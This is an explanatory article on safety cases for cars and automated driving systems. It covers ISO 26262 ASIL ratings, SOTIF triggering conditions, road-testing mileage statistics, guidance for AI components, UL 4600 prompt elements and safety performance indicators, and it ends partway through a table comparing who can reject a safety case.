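# Automotive and autonomous vehicle safety cases: ISO 26262, SOTIF and UL 4600

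## What a safety case is, and the one ISO 26262 requires

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer makes a claim, supports it with evidence such as test results, analyses and records, and argues why that evidence is enough. itemis' *Safety Case*, a guide from a maker of engineering software, uses a car's brakes as its example. The claim is that the car meets the goal "avoid unintended braking". The argument is that engineers derived requirements from that goal, then implemented and verified each one. The evidence would be the test reports for each requirement. A sceptic could then question whether the engineers missed a requirement or whether a test was too lenient.

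Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* (2020) that British defence, nuclear and rail projects have long needed a safety case before certification. Car makers adopted the practice later. Palin, Ward and colleagues observed in *ISO 26262 safety cases* (2011) that no formal rule yet required car makers to write an explicit safety case. A vehicle's safety case was implicit in its compliance with many regulations and standards.

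Three standards now shape safety cases for road vehicles. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), deals with hazards that arise when nothing has failed. UL 4600 covers the whole safety case for a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. An ADS is designed for particular roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the "given environment" of the safety case, so a sound case for dry city streets does not show that the vehicle is safe on a motorway in snow.

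### From a malfunction to an ASIL

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to cars. IEC 61508 is designed around systems like industrial plants, where a separate protection system can often shut the machinery down. That separation is seldom possible in a car, because its safety depends on how the control systems themselves behave. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. The second, ISO (2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles. Both editions set out a series of development steps, each of which produces work products, the documents or results that the standard requires.

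The chain starts with the item, which is the system or group of systems that carries out one function of the vehicle. An airbag system is one example. The developer describes what the item does, its boundary, the laws that apply to it and its known hazards. Frese, Hatebur and Aryus call this definition a "snapshot" in *Deriving safety requirements according to ISO 26262 for complex systems*. Engineers update it when functions change, but not when they later derive new safety requirements.

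Next comes the hazard analysis and risk assessment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car braking hard for no reason. Frese and colleagues describe the analysis as a thought experiment: the team assumes that the system has failed and works out what the car would do. To avoid overlooking a kind of failure, the team runs each function through guide words such as "no", "unintended", "late", "more" and "inverted". For an electric steering-column lock, "unintended" means that the column locks while the driver needs to steer. The team then sets each malfunction in different driving situations, since a failure that is harmless in a car park may kill on a motorway. A hazard in a particular situation is a hazardous event, and each one gets three scores:

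- Severity is the extent of the injuries, from S0 (none) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).
- Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability is the ability of the people at risk to avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The team assumes the part has failed and grades what would follow, so the scores do not depend on how often the part fails.

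A table in the standard turns the three scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A (least strict) to D (strictest) that sets how much rigour a safety requirement needs. Adding the scores reproduces the table: a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, falls under "quality management" (QM), meaning the ordinary care of a competent manufacturer is enough. Of the 36 possible combinations without a zero, half get no ASIL and only one gets a D.

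Unintended full braking at motorway speed is rated ASIL D if few people could prevent the crash (C3), because a collision at that speed can kill (S3) and cars spend much of their time on motorways (E4), which brings the total to 10. If the team can show that most drivers, including whoever is following behind, would keep control, controllability drops to C2, the total to 9, and the requirement to ASIL C. Because a single judgement about human reactions can change the grade for the whole development effort, Frese and colleagues want a written rationale for every score, and ISO 26262 requires the developer to test the assumptions about controllability later, during safety validation.

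### From safety goals to tested hardware

Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs at least one safety goal, a top-level requirement that is given the same ASIL as the event. ISO (2018) illustrates the steps that follow with an airbag. The hazard is unintended deployment, and the safety goal is that the airbag deploys only in a crash that requires it. A functional safety concept then states what the system must do to meet the goal, such as detect a collision by a second, redundant route. A technical safety concept states how the system will do this, in this case with two independent accelerometers pointing along different axes and two independent firing circuits that must both close before the airbag inflates. Detailed hardware and software requirements come last.

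Safety requirements inherit the ASIL of the safety goal they come from. Where two redundant elements perform the same function, a developer may split the requirement between them and give each part a lower ASIL. This is called ASIL decomposition, and it requires the developer to show that no single cause can disable both elements.

Engineers verify the system by working back up through the same levels. They test hardware and software against their requirements, inject faults to see whether the safety mechanisms catch them, and finally validate the safety goals on the vehicle.

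ISO 26262 treats systematic failures and random hardware failures differently. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design or specification, and every software fault is of this kind. The standard sets no target rate for them, but a higher ASIL requires stricter methods of design, review and testing. Random hardware failures come from physical causes such as wear, and they have a numerical target. For ASIL D, Part 5 of the standard sets it below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or fewer than one violation of the safety goal in 100 million hours of operation. All the components that contribute to a goal must meet the target together, as Frese and colleagues explain, so the manufacturer has to divide it among its suppliers. Because the target covers only random hardware failures, a braking system could meet it and still brake hard at the wrong time because of a programming error.

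### What the safety case must contain, and who reviews it

Part 2 of the 2011 edition requires a safety case for any item with a safety goal at ASIL B, C or D, and recommends one at ASIL A. The case should "progressively compile the work products" of the safety lifecycle. This wording left room for dispute over whether an organized collection of work products was enough. Senden (2014), in *Safety Case Standards and Experience*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that the collection was the safety case, and that the standard fixed the contents of the work products so closely that any argument was "already pretty much set". Patrick Graydon, a researcher at Mälardalen University in Sweden, replied that Part 1 defines a safety case as an argument that the item's safety requirements are complete and satisfied by evidence. He concluded that a team that writes no argument does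 not comply, because Part 2 makes those definitions binding.

The text supports Graydon's position better. Senden also dismissed Part 10, the guideline to the standard, as only a draft, but ISO had published it in August 2012. That part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), calls for a safety case to make a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument", supported by evidence, that the item poses no unreasonable risk in its intended setting. Risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable by society's current standards. Part 10 lists three elements (the requirements, the argument and the evidence) and warns that developers often neglect the argument, leaving readers with many pages of evidence and no explanation of how it relates to the safety objectives. Part 10 is only guidance, though, and where it conflicts with another part, the other part prevails. The second edition brought the definition closer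 to Graydon's position. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for automotive software, uses the newer wording, which requires an argument that "functional safety is achieved". This is a stronger claim than that a list of requirements is complete and satisfied.

Three kinds of check apply to all this material. In a confirmation review, someone other than the author checks a key work product, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, against the standard's requirements. A functional safety audit checks whether the team carried out the required processes. A functional safety assessment, the broadest of the three, includes the other two, evaluates whether the safety measures are adequate, and ends with a recommendation to accept the item's functional safety, accept it conditionally or reject it.

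The higher the ASIL, the further the reviewer must stand from the team. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a Chinese guide for engineers, explains the four levels of independence. At I0 the check is advisable, and if it takes place a different person should do it. At I1 the check is compulsory and needs a different person. I2 calls for someone from another team with a different direct superior. I3 calls for someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority over release. In the 2011 edition the levels fell out as follows:

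| Highest ASIL of the item | Review of the safety case | Functional safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A | I0 | No recommendation for or against |
| B | I1 | I0; the developer may omit it |
| C | I2 | I2 |
| D | I3 | I3 |

The review of the hazard analysis is stricter and requires I3 for every grade. That makes sense, because a score set too low at the start lowers the rigour of everything after it. Even I3 allows the reviewer to work for the same company, so an ASIL D safety case can go from first draft to final acceptance without anyone outside the company reading it.

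A supplier that makes one component can assess only that component. Under ISO 26262, an assessor appointed by the vehicle manufacturer makes the final judgement on the complete item. If none of a supplier's parts is rated above ASIL A, the standard does not require an assessment at the supplier's premises, even when the finished item has an ASIL D safety goal.

### Process and product

A developer can satisfy every clause described so far without explaining why the car is safe. Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues call standards of this type "predominantly process based" in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*. They turned the clauses of the standard into an argument almost mechanically. Where the standard orders a sequence of steps, they rewrote each step as a claim and reversed the order, so that "functional safety concept is verified" rests on "safety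 goals are verified", and so on down to the definition of the item. This method worked for 218 of the 349 core requirements. An argument built this way shows that the team took the prescribed steps and had the input each step needed, but it would read much the same whether the team had designed a good airbag or a mediocre one.

*Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2013) reports that many safety cases written for the standard were mainly about process. It draws on the experience of its nine authors, most of whom worked for car makers, suppliers or engineering firms. The worst safety cases were bulky documents that paraphrased the standard's requirements. Manufacturers received long lists of requirements and work products from their suppliers and then had to hold question-and-answer sessions to learn why the design was safe.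 They often found that the engineers had never written their reasoning down.

Their remedy stays within the standard. They argue that every compliant item has the same structure, in which safety goals address hazardous events, functional requirements address safety goals, and technical, hardware and software requirements follow. Writing out that structure again adds little. The safety case should focus on why each level is good enough for the level above, since those reasons differ from one product to the next.

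They work this through for an electric car that accelerates by itself while manoeuvring slowly among pedestrians. The event is rated S2, E3 and C3, which adds up to 8 and gives ASIL B. Their safety goal is that acceleration must not exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second, which is more precise than forbidding all unintended acceleration. They argue that below this threshold the driver can still slow down and stop before hitting anyone, so the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the safety measure, would rate as controllable if the hazard analysis were repeated.

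The design then has to keep the car under the threshold. Two independent sensors read the accelerator pedal, and the controller compares their readings. The controller also checks its own torque request against the pedal position, and the power inverter checks the electricity it delivers against that request. If any comparison fails, the system caps the torque at a level too low to break the safety goal. An assessor can now challenge particular claims, such as the claim that a startled driver stops in time at 1.5 metres per second squared. That claim might never come up in a process-based case.

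The example is persuasive, but it is only one, and its technical details are abstracted for commercial reasons and the grounds for the three scores left out for brevity. Birch and colleagues report benefits such as earlier discovery of weak spots and less rework, but they draw on their own experience and don't compare vehicles developed with and without such arguments. A product-based argument also still needs process claims, because no test of the finished car can show that the hazard list is complete. Chowdhury and colleagues ask for a separate claim that the list is complete, supported by the thoroughness of the search and the expertise of the people who did it. Martin, Krammer and colleagues, in *Process- and Product-based Lines of Argument*, propose building the two kinds of argument in one workflow.

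The second edition, published in 2018, partly addressed the criticism. Under the first, the reviewer of a safety case confirmed its "completeness", which largely meant checking that the work products existed and were consistent with one another. ISO lists "objective oriented confirmation measures" among the main changes in the second edition, and reviewers now also have to judge whether a work product is correct and adequate. Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, so it is harder to know how far practice has changed. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, treats compliance as the minimum for the state of the art in functional safety, and generally not as sufficient for a safe product.

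### Where the standard stops

Controllability depends on someone being there to take control. ISO lets the developer take credit for the driver "or the other persons at risk", but in an ordinary car that mostly means the driver, so much of the credit is lost without one. In the braking example, the person in the car behind might still react in time, but nobody in the driverless car can release the brakes. In the example of the electric car among pedestrians, the argument fails completely, because the 1.5-metre threshold is safe only if a driver notices and stops. A developer of an ADS can score such events C3 and accept the higher ASIL, which requires more rigour against faults. The design must still provide a safe state to replace "warn the driver and switch off".

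The other, wider limit is that both editions explicitly exclude the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well a system does its job when it works as designed. If the camera, computer and brakes all work perfectly but the software mistakes a shadow for a lorry and abruptly stops the car on the motorway, the hazard is the same one rated ASIL D above. But no part has malfunctioned, so the ISO 26262 argument does not cover it. This matters more for an ADS, which has to interpret whatever it meets on the road, than for an airbag, whose task is narrow enough for engineers to specify closely.

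A third edition is in development, but it does not seem likely to close this gap. The draft of Part 7, ISO's *Road vehicles*, still says that the document "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems". Work on the new Part 3 began in October 2024, according to DIN's project entry, *Road vehicles*, and comments on a working draft of Part 1 closed in March 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's record. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast a release no earlier than 2027, and the 2018 edition remains current.

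## SOTIF: hazards in a vehicle with no fault

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe, whereas under ISO 21448 they examine the function itself. ISO first published it in 2019 as a publicly available specification, a provisional form of standard, for systems that assist a human driver. The full standard (ISO, 2022) extended the scope to every level of driving automation and added a clause on vehicles already in use. It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the vehicle's surroundings, so it does not cover conventional airbags. ISO now lists it as due for revision.

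### From a road sign to a collision

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision looks imminent. In an example from ISO, a car's AEB mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway, even though the sensors, computer and brakes have no faults.

The cause is a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the system's specification or a limit of its performance. Here, the software cannot reliably tell some signs from vehicles. When a triggering condition activates this weakness, such as a large metal sign on a bend, straight ahead of the car, the result is hazardous behaviour, namely unintended braking. The braking causes harm only if someone is in danger, such as the driver of a car close behind, and no one prevents the collision.

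A gap in the specification can be harder to find than a weak sensor, because the vehicle may pass every test of its requirements. If the list of signs to recognise omits an uncommon road sign, the software meets its specification even though it misses that sign.

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces such chains for a driverless test robot with four lidars, which measure distance with laser light. In heavy fog, the lidars could register the fog as an object and make the robot brake unnecessarily. In heavy rain, the hazard is instead that the robot fails to stop in time. At 50 km/h, with a one-second response time and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the paper's formula gives a minimum safe distance of about 40 metres. If a wet road halved the braking, the same formula would give about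 65 metres, and the robot could hit an obstacle that it had detected correctly.

People can also contribute to the chain by using the system in a way the manufacturer did not intend. ISO includes such misuse if it is reasonably foreseeable. Misuse is direct if it can trigger the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. It is indirect if it makes the outcome worse or harder to prevent. For example, a driver who falls asleep while supervising a steering assistant does not cause a steering error but cannot correct it. Deliberate abuse is out of scope. The draft standard, ISO (2021), gives the example of a fake hand that fools the steering wheel sensor.

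Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. They conclude that SOTIF itself is not clearly defined, and propose to define each term in turn, starting from harm. Without a shared definition, one company could count every unintended braking and another only the hardest, and their failure rates would not be comparable.

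### Known and unknown scenarios

Nobody can list every triggering condition in advance, so engineers also sort driving scenarios by what they know about them. This gives four areas:

| | The vehicle copes safely | The vehicle behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the scenario | Area 1: AEB ignores an ordinary sign, as tests confirm | Area 2: AEB brakes for a sign on a bend, and engineers have yet to fix it |
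| The developer does not know it | Area 4: AEB would ignore a roadside sculpture that nobody thought to test | Area 3: AEB would brake for a roadside sculpture that nobody thought to test |

Engineers shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use, and then showing that the measure works. They shrink area 3 by discovering scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving. Each discovery first enlarges area 2, so a longer list of known problems can be a sign of progress. Experts interviewed for *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) thought it unlikely that a developer could ever empty area 3. Any scenarios that remain there are part of the residual risk.

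### From specification to monitoring

The work starts with a description of the function, its ODD, its sensors and their known limits, so that readers of the safety case know which system the claims cover. The team then looks for hazardous behaviour, much as in ISO 26262 hazard analysis, but without assigning ASILs. It may set a behaviour aside only if every hazard that could result is harmless or generally controllable. Unintended braking cannot be set aside, because the driver behind cannot always stop in time.

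For each behaviour that remains, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, a threshold fixed in advance for deciding that the risk is low enough. In the standard's AEB example, unintended braking must be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) calculates the limit by dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If vehicles covered a trillion kilometres and had 500,000 such collisions, the limit would be one unintended braking per 2 million kilometres, which gives the safety case a claim that evidence could refute. The limit is strict because not every unintended braking ends in a collision, though counting collisions that AEB cannot prevent makes it more lenient.

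A developer may instead argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Becker and colleagues want a minimum standard alongside that principle. Otherwise a company could release a dangerous system because it found no affordable remedy.

Engineers then search systematically for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Where the vehicle's response is unacceptable, they change the design, restrict the function or arrange for a driver to take over, then return to the specification and repeat the analysis. The results are used in the safety case to explain why each known cause is under control.

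Once no further change seems necessary, the developer plans the tests and turns each acceptance criterion into a validation target, such as no unintended braking over a set distance. Tests of known scenarios check whether the sensors, planning software, brakes and complete vehicle cope with the conditions the analysis identified. Tests of unknown scenarios, such as long drives on public roads, provide evidence about the conditions it missed. Reviewers then examine the results and the argument and recommend whether to release the system. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles in use, partly to check whether its estimate of the residual risk was right. If the estimate was too low, the manufacturer needs to revise the argument for release.

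### NHTSA's study of a highway system

Becker and colleagues tried out the analytical steps for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They analyzed a hypothetical Level 3 "highway chauffeur", which drives itself on divided highways but needs a person ready to take over on request. They considered only lane keeping and lane changes, and ran no simulations or road tests. They also had to extend the 2019 specification, which formally covered only driver assistance.

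They listed the limits of the camera, radar, maps and nine algorithms, then looked for commands that would be unsafe in particular circumstances. A federal database of fatal crashes suggested some of those circumstances. The study identified four hazards:

- leaving the lane or the road
- moving into an occupied space
- failing to complete a lane change
- interfering with a more important safety system

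It also produced 81 triggering events and 126 possible countermeasures. Of the events, 59 came from limits of the system and 22 from its interaction with people or from misuse. In one event, the lane markings are missing and the system follows the vehicle ahead, whose driver is swerving. A possible countermeasure is to compare that vehicle's path with fixed landmarks.

The totals are a poor measure of how complete the search was. The 2019 specification did not settle how finely to divide triggering events, so "the lane markings are covered" could count as one event or as dozens, with separate events for snow, leaves, mud and so on. Becker and colleagues thought it unlikely that any analysis would capture every triggering event. Their treatment of misuse is also questionable. The experts they interviewed classed deliberately ignoring a request to take over as abuse and therefore outside SOTIF,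 although a manufacturer can easily foresee that some drivers will do it.

The study also offers a formula for the part the driver plays:

F ≥ P₁ × [P₂ × P₃ + (1 − P₂) × P₄]

F is the highest acceptable probability of an event that nobody controls. P₁ is the probability of meeting a triggering condition that requires the driver to take over, and P₂ is the probability that the system does not detect its error and so gives no warning. P₃ is the probability that an unwarned driver fails to prevent harm, and P₄ is the same probability for a warned driver. Suppose the system misses one error in ten, unwarned drivers fail half the time and warned drivers fail 2% of the time. The expression in brackets is then 0.068, and almost three quarters of it comes from undetected errors. On these invented figures, better self-monitoring would help more than a louder alarm. Becker and colleagues note that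 real data for the four probabilities are not readily available.

### How far a vehicle must drive

Road testing for unknown scenarios needs a stopping point. Suppose fatal accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the developer needs that chance to be no more than 5%, so n must be at least −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) derives the same minimum. For a limit of one death per 100 million miles, the vehicle must cover about 300 million miles without a death.

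Allowing for one death raises the required distance to 474 million miles, because the chance of at most one event, e^(−rn)(1 + rn), falls to 5% when rn is about 4.74. The developer has to choose the rule beforehand. A company that plans for 300 million miles but extends the test to 474 million if one death occurs has about a 7.6% chance of passing a vehicle that is exactly at the limit, instead of 5%.

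The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reproduces this figure and RAND's lower ones of 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, which are both more common than deaths. But a good record on minor crashes does not establish a good record on deaths, because different triggering conditions may cause fatal crashes.

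A test that allows no deaths would also fail many good vehicles. A vehicle with half the maximum acceptable death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death. RAND calculated that a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement over human drivers.

Prior evidence can shorten road testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses a Bayesian method, which combines test results with what the developer had grounds to believe beforehand, to reduce the death-free miles needed from 275 million to 69 million. The reduction depends on how well founded that earlier belief is, so the safety case has to justify it.

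Distance is a smaller obstacle than it was when *Certified Control* (2021) put the robotaxi company Waymo's total at 20 million miles. Changes to the vehicle are harder to deal with, because the formula holds only if r stays constant. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) takes the strict view that a developer who changes one line of planning code must accumulate the miles again, since nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. The old miles may remain valid after a small change to the indicator lights, but the safety claim then also depends on an engineering argument about the change, which the mileage cannot prove.

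A new ODD weakens the result in a similar way. If 1% of the 300 million miles were in snow, those 3 million miles support a limit of one death per million miles in snow, which is a hundred times weaker than the limit from the full 300 million. If none of the miles were in snow, they provide no direct evidence about driving in snow.

### What simulation can replace

A simulator can repeat billions of miles of driving after every software update. Engineers can skip most of the empty road by sampling difficult scenarios more often than a car would meet them, then weighting the results by how common those scenarios are. Suppose a car meets a vehicle cutting in on a wet road once per 1,000 miles. Simulating 10,000 of these cut-ins tests as many as the car would meet in 10 million miles of driving. If the car fails in five of them, the estimated rate is one such failure per 2 million miles.

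That estimate needs an accurate frequency and a simulator that reproduces spray, reflections and the other driver's behaviour. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues describe realistic sensor models as very complex to develop. Scenario sampling also cannot cover a kind of event that nobody put into the simulator. The experts in NHTSA's study therefore combined the methods, using road tests to discover new scenarios and simulation to test many variations of each one.

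Betschinske and colleagues compared proposals for reducing road tests and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a document on automated driving, which suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world testing as a current driver-assistance system. If developers derive the test distance for higher levels of automation as they do for assistance systems, it is too long to be feasible. Following the draft's suggestion may be practical, but other evidence must then justify driving less than the derived distance.

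### Learned components

ISO 21448 explicitly covers functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence. Machine learning makes them harder to find, because engineers don't write down every rule the software follows. A network learns from examples what a pedestrian looks like, so a gap in the training data can act like a gap in the specification.

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It covers both faults in these components and inadequate outputs that occur without one. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage the data as part of the safety work, and build an assurance argument for the component that feeds into the vehicle's safety case. For a pedestrian detector, they would have to report in the case how many pedestrians it found and also explain why the training and test data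 represent the people and conditions in the ODD.

This approach is easiest to apply when the learned component has a definite task. End-to-end driving uses a single AI model for everything from perception to decision. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on such models to the UN working group on automated driving, which maintains UN Regulation No. 185 on approving these systems. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan sees benefits in flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It also lists difficulties, which are that people have limited insight into how the model reaches a decision, its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

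Each of these interferes with SOTIF analysis. Becker and colleagues could trace a bad lane change to the algorithm that located the lane or the one that tracked other cars, but an end-to-end model may have no separate parts to inspect. Engineers can see that the car brakes for a certain sign but may not be able to tell which feature of the scene triggered the braking. If they cannot reproduce the event, they will also struggle to show that retraining fixed the problem. Japan proposes that the group first identify the problems, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

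Later that month, the Netherlands put a different proposal to a separate UN group on AI. Regulators would oversee how a company manages its data, model development, testing and changes, and would not need to approve each updated model. That would suit software that changes often, but a well-run process can still produce an unsafe update, so the safety case would still need evidence about the updated model.

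## UL 4600 and the laws that ask for a safety case

Under ISO 26262, the safety case is one of many work products, but under UL 4600, an assessor judges the safety case itself. UL 4600 lists what the case must discuss and leaves the developer to argue that the answers are good enough. It does not specify which sensors to fit or how far to drive before launch.

Underwriters Laboratories (2020), an American standards organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard covers vehicles that drive with no human supervising them, and the first edition used light passenger and cargo vehicles as its example. The second edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for safety cases, hazards, sensors and assessment, and added one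 that occupants can get out safely whenever they choose. The third and latest edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

### What the case must discuss

Much of the standard consists of lists of topics, which it calls prompt elements. They cover hazards, sensors, machine learning, software tools, maintenance and the vehicle's dealings with people who are not driving it, such as passengers and police officers. Many entries are there because engineers have overlooked the point before. Each has one of four grades:

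- Mandatory: the safety case must cover the topic, without exception.
- Required: the developer may leave the topic out only if it cannot apply to the vehicle.
- Highly recommended: the developer may leave it out but must give a serious reason.
- Recommended: the topic is optional, and leaving it out needs no reason.

A delivery robot company could omit a required topic about passengers if its robot has no seats, but a robotaxi company could not omit it by arguing that its passengers rarely cause trouble. If a company omits a highly recommended topic, its reason becomes part of the safety case, so an assessor can challenge it like any other argument.

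The scope of UL 4600's third edition, in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, includes reasonably foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, whereas ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse. For information security, UL 4600 requires little more than a security plan. According to the scope, the standard's requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and design teams are expected to add their own topics.

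Developers do not have to repeat work done under the other standards. An ISO 26262 hazard analysis or a SOTIF study of triggering conditions can serve as evidence, provided the developer explains which claim it supports. Writing that explanation can reveal a mismatch, such as an ASIL that was set lower because a driver was expected to intervene, when the vehicle no longer has a driver.

### One claim, from argument to refutation

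Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that "the vehicle does not enter closed work zones". It first has to define "closed" and "enter". It might treat a zone as closed if cones, barriers, signs or a worker with a flag shut it to traffic, and count an entry when any wheel crosses the zone's boundary.

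The argument then divides the claim into parts, so that the vehicle can enter a closed zone only if one of them fails:

- The vehicle recognises the closure in time to stop.
- Having recognised it, the vehicle drives around it or stops.
- If the vehicle is unsure, it stops short and contacts a remote assistant.
- The remote assistant does not send it in.

Evidence for the first part could include track tests with cones missing, knocked over or hidden behind a lorry, and a SOTIF analysis of conditions such as low sun. ISO 26262 test reports could show that the vehicle still stops after a fault in a brake circuit. Recorded calls would show how often remote assistants give bad advice. An assessor might point out that police sometimes close a road with only a parked patrol car. The definition would then need revising, even if the vehicle had passed every test.

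A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. If this claim is read literally, a single entry into a closure refutes it, so a company that expects an occasional entry has to restate the claim as a rate before launch. If the limit is one entry per 10,000 closures and the fleet encounters 200 closures a day, then by the 3/r rule for road testing, the company would need 30,000 closures without an entry, or 150 days of driving, to be 95% confident of meeting the limit.

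After launch, the SPI could be the number of times the fleet drives into a closed work zone in every 20,000 closures it meets, which takes 100 days. A fleet exactly at the limit would average two entries. If the threshold were six, that fleet would reach it by chance about 1.7% of the time. A fleet five times worse than the limit would reach it about 93% of the time, but would have driven into about ten closed work zones by the end of the 100 days.

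The company therefore needs an earlier warning, and can get one by attaching a second SPI to the first part of the argument. It might allow at most one closure in 100 to go unrecognised until the car is less than 65 metres away, the wet-road distance at 50 km/h in the SOTIF example. That permits 14 late recognitions a week. If a software update raises that to 40, the company will know within days, possibly before any car has entered a closed zone.

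Both indicators have a weakness, since a car that never recognises a closure will not log that it missed one. The company therefore has to compare its logs with city roadwork permits, police reports and a sample of human-reviewed video. When an SPI crosses its threshold, the company has to address the claim, whether by fixing the software, keeping its cars off the affected roads or arguing for a different threshold.

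### What the standard leaves to the developer

UL 4600 sets no pass marks for driving and no acceptable level of risk. The developer has to choose both and defend the choice, including whether one entry per 10,000 closures is good enough. Two companies could both conform even if one promised to match the average human driver and the other promised to be ten times safer.

UL 4600 does not set rules for road tests with a safety driver, where safety depends heavily on whether the driver is paying attention. It also does not require a company to publish its safety case, so a passenger may learn that a robotaxi conforms to the standard without learning what level of risk the company accepted.

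To conform to UL 4600, a developer checks its own safety case against the standard in a self-assessment (the first edition called this a self-audit), and an independent assessor then examines the case. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor may be an employee of the company, although Koopman encourages developers to hire an outside firm. A developer that passes receives no special certificate. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that nobody has to pay UL or any other firm for an assessment. This keeps the cost down, but an employee may find it hard to reject a safety case when the company has already announced a launch date. ISO 26262's strictest level of independence has the same weakness.

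### The confirmation-bias objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show how the system could become dangerous instead.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones that concentrated on risk, and suggested renaming them "risk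 cases".

UL 4600 offers several defences. Its prompt lists make authors consider failures they did not choose to look for, and name common bad arguments to avoid. The independent assessor looks for gaps. Developers use SPIs to keep looking for contrary evidence after launch, whereas the Nimrod's safety case had no comparable process.

These defences help most when somebody has already thought of the problem. A company that never considered work zones will have no claim about them, and so no SPI to refute it. Its engineers could still discover the gap by investigating an odd near miss, if they treat it as a flaw in the argument and not just as a software bug. An independent assessor can fail too. The inquiry found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser had signed off work it should have rejected. The standard makes one-sided reasoning easier to spot, but somebody must also be willing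 to reject it and have the power to do so.

### Who can refuse the case

UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The new laws and bills use the same basic idea but give different people the power to read a safety case and reject it:

| Text | Who reads the case | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The developer and an independent assessor | The assessor can find that it does not conform, but cannot stop a launch |
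| UN Regulation No. 185 | A national approval authority | The authority, before the vehicle goes on sale |
| Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 | Whoever national law names | Whoever national law names |
| SELF DRIVE Act (a US bill) | The US regulator, if it asks | Nobody before sale |

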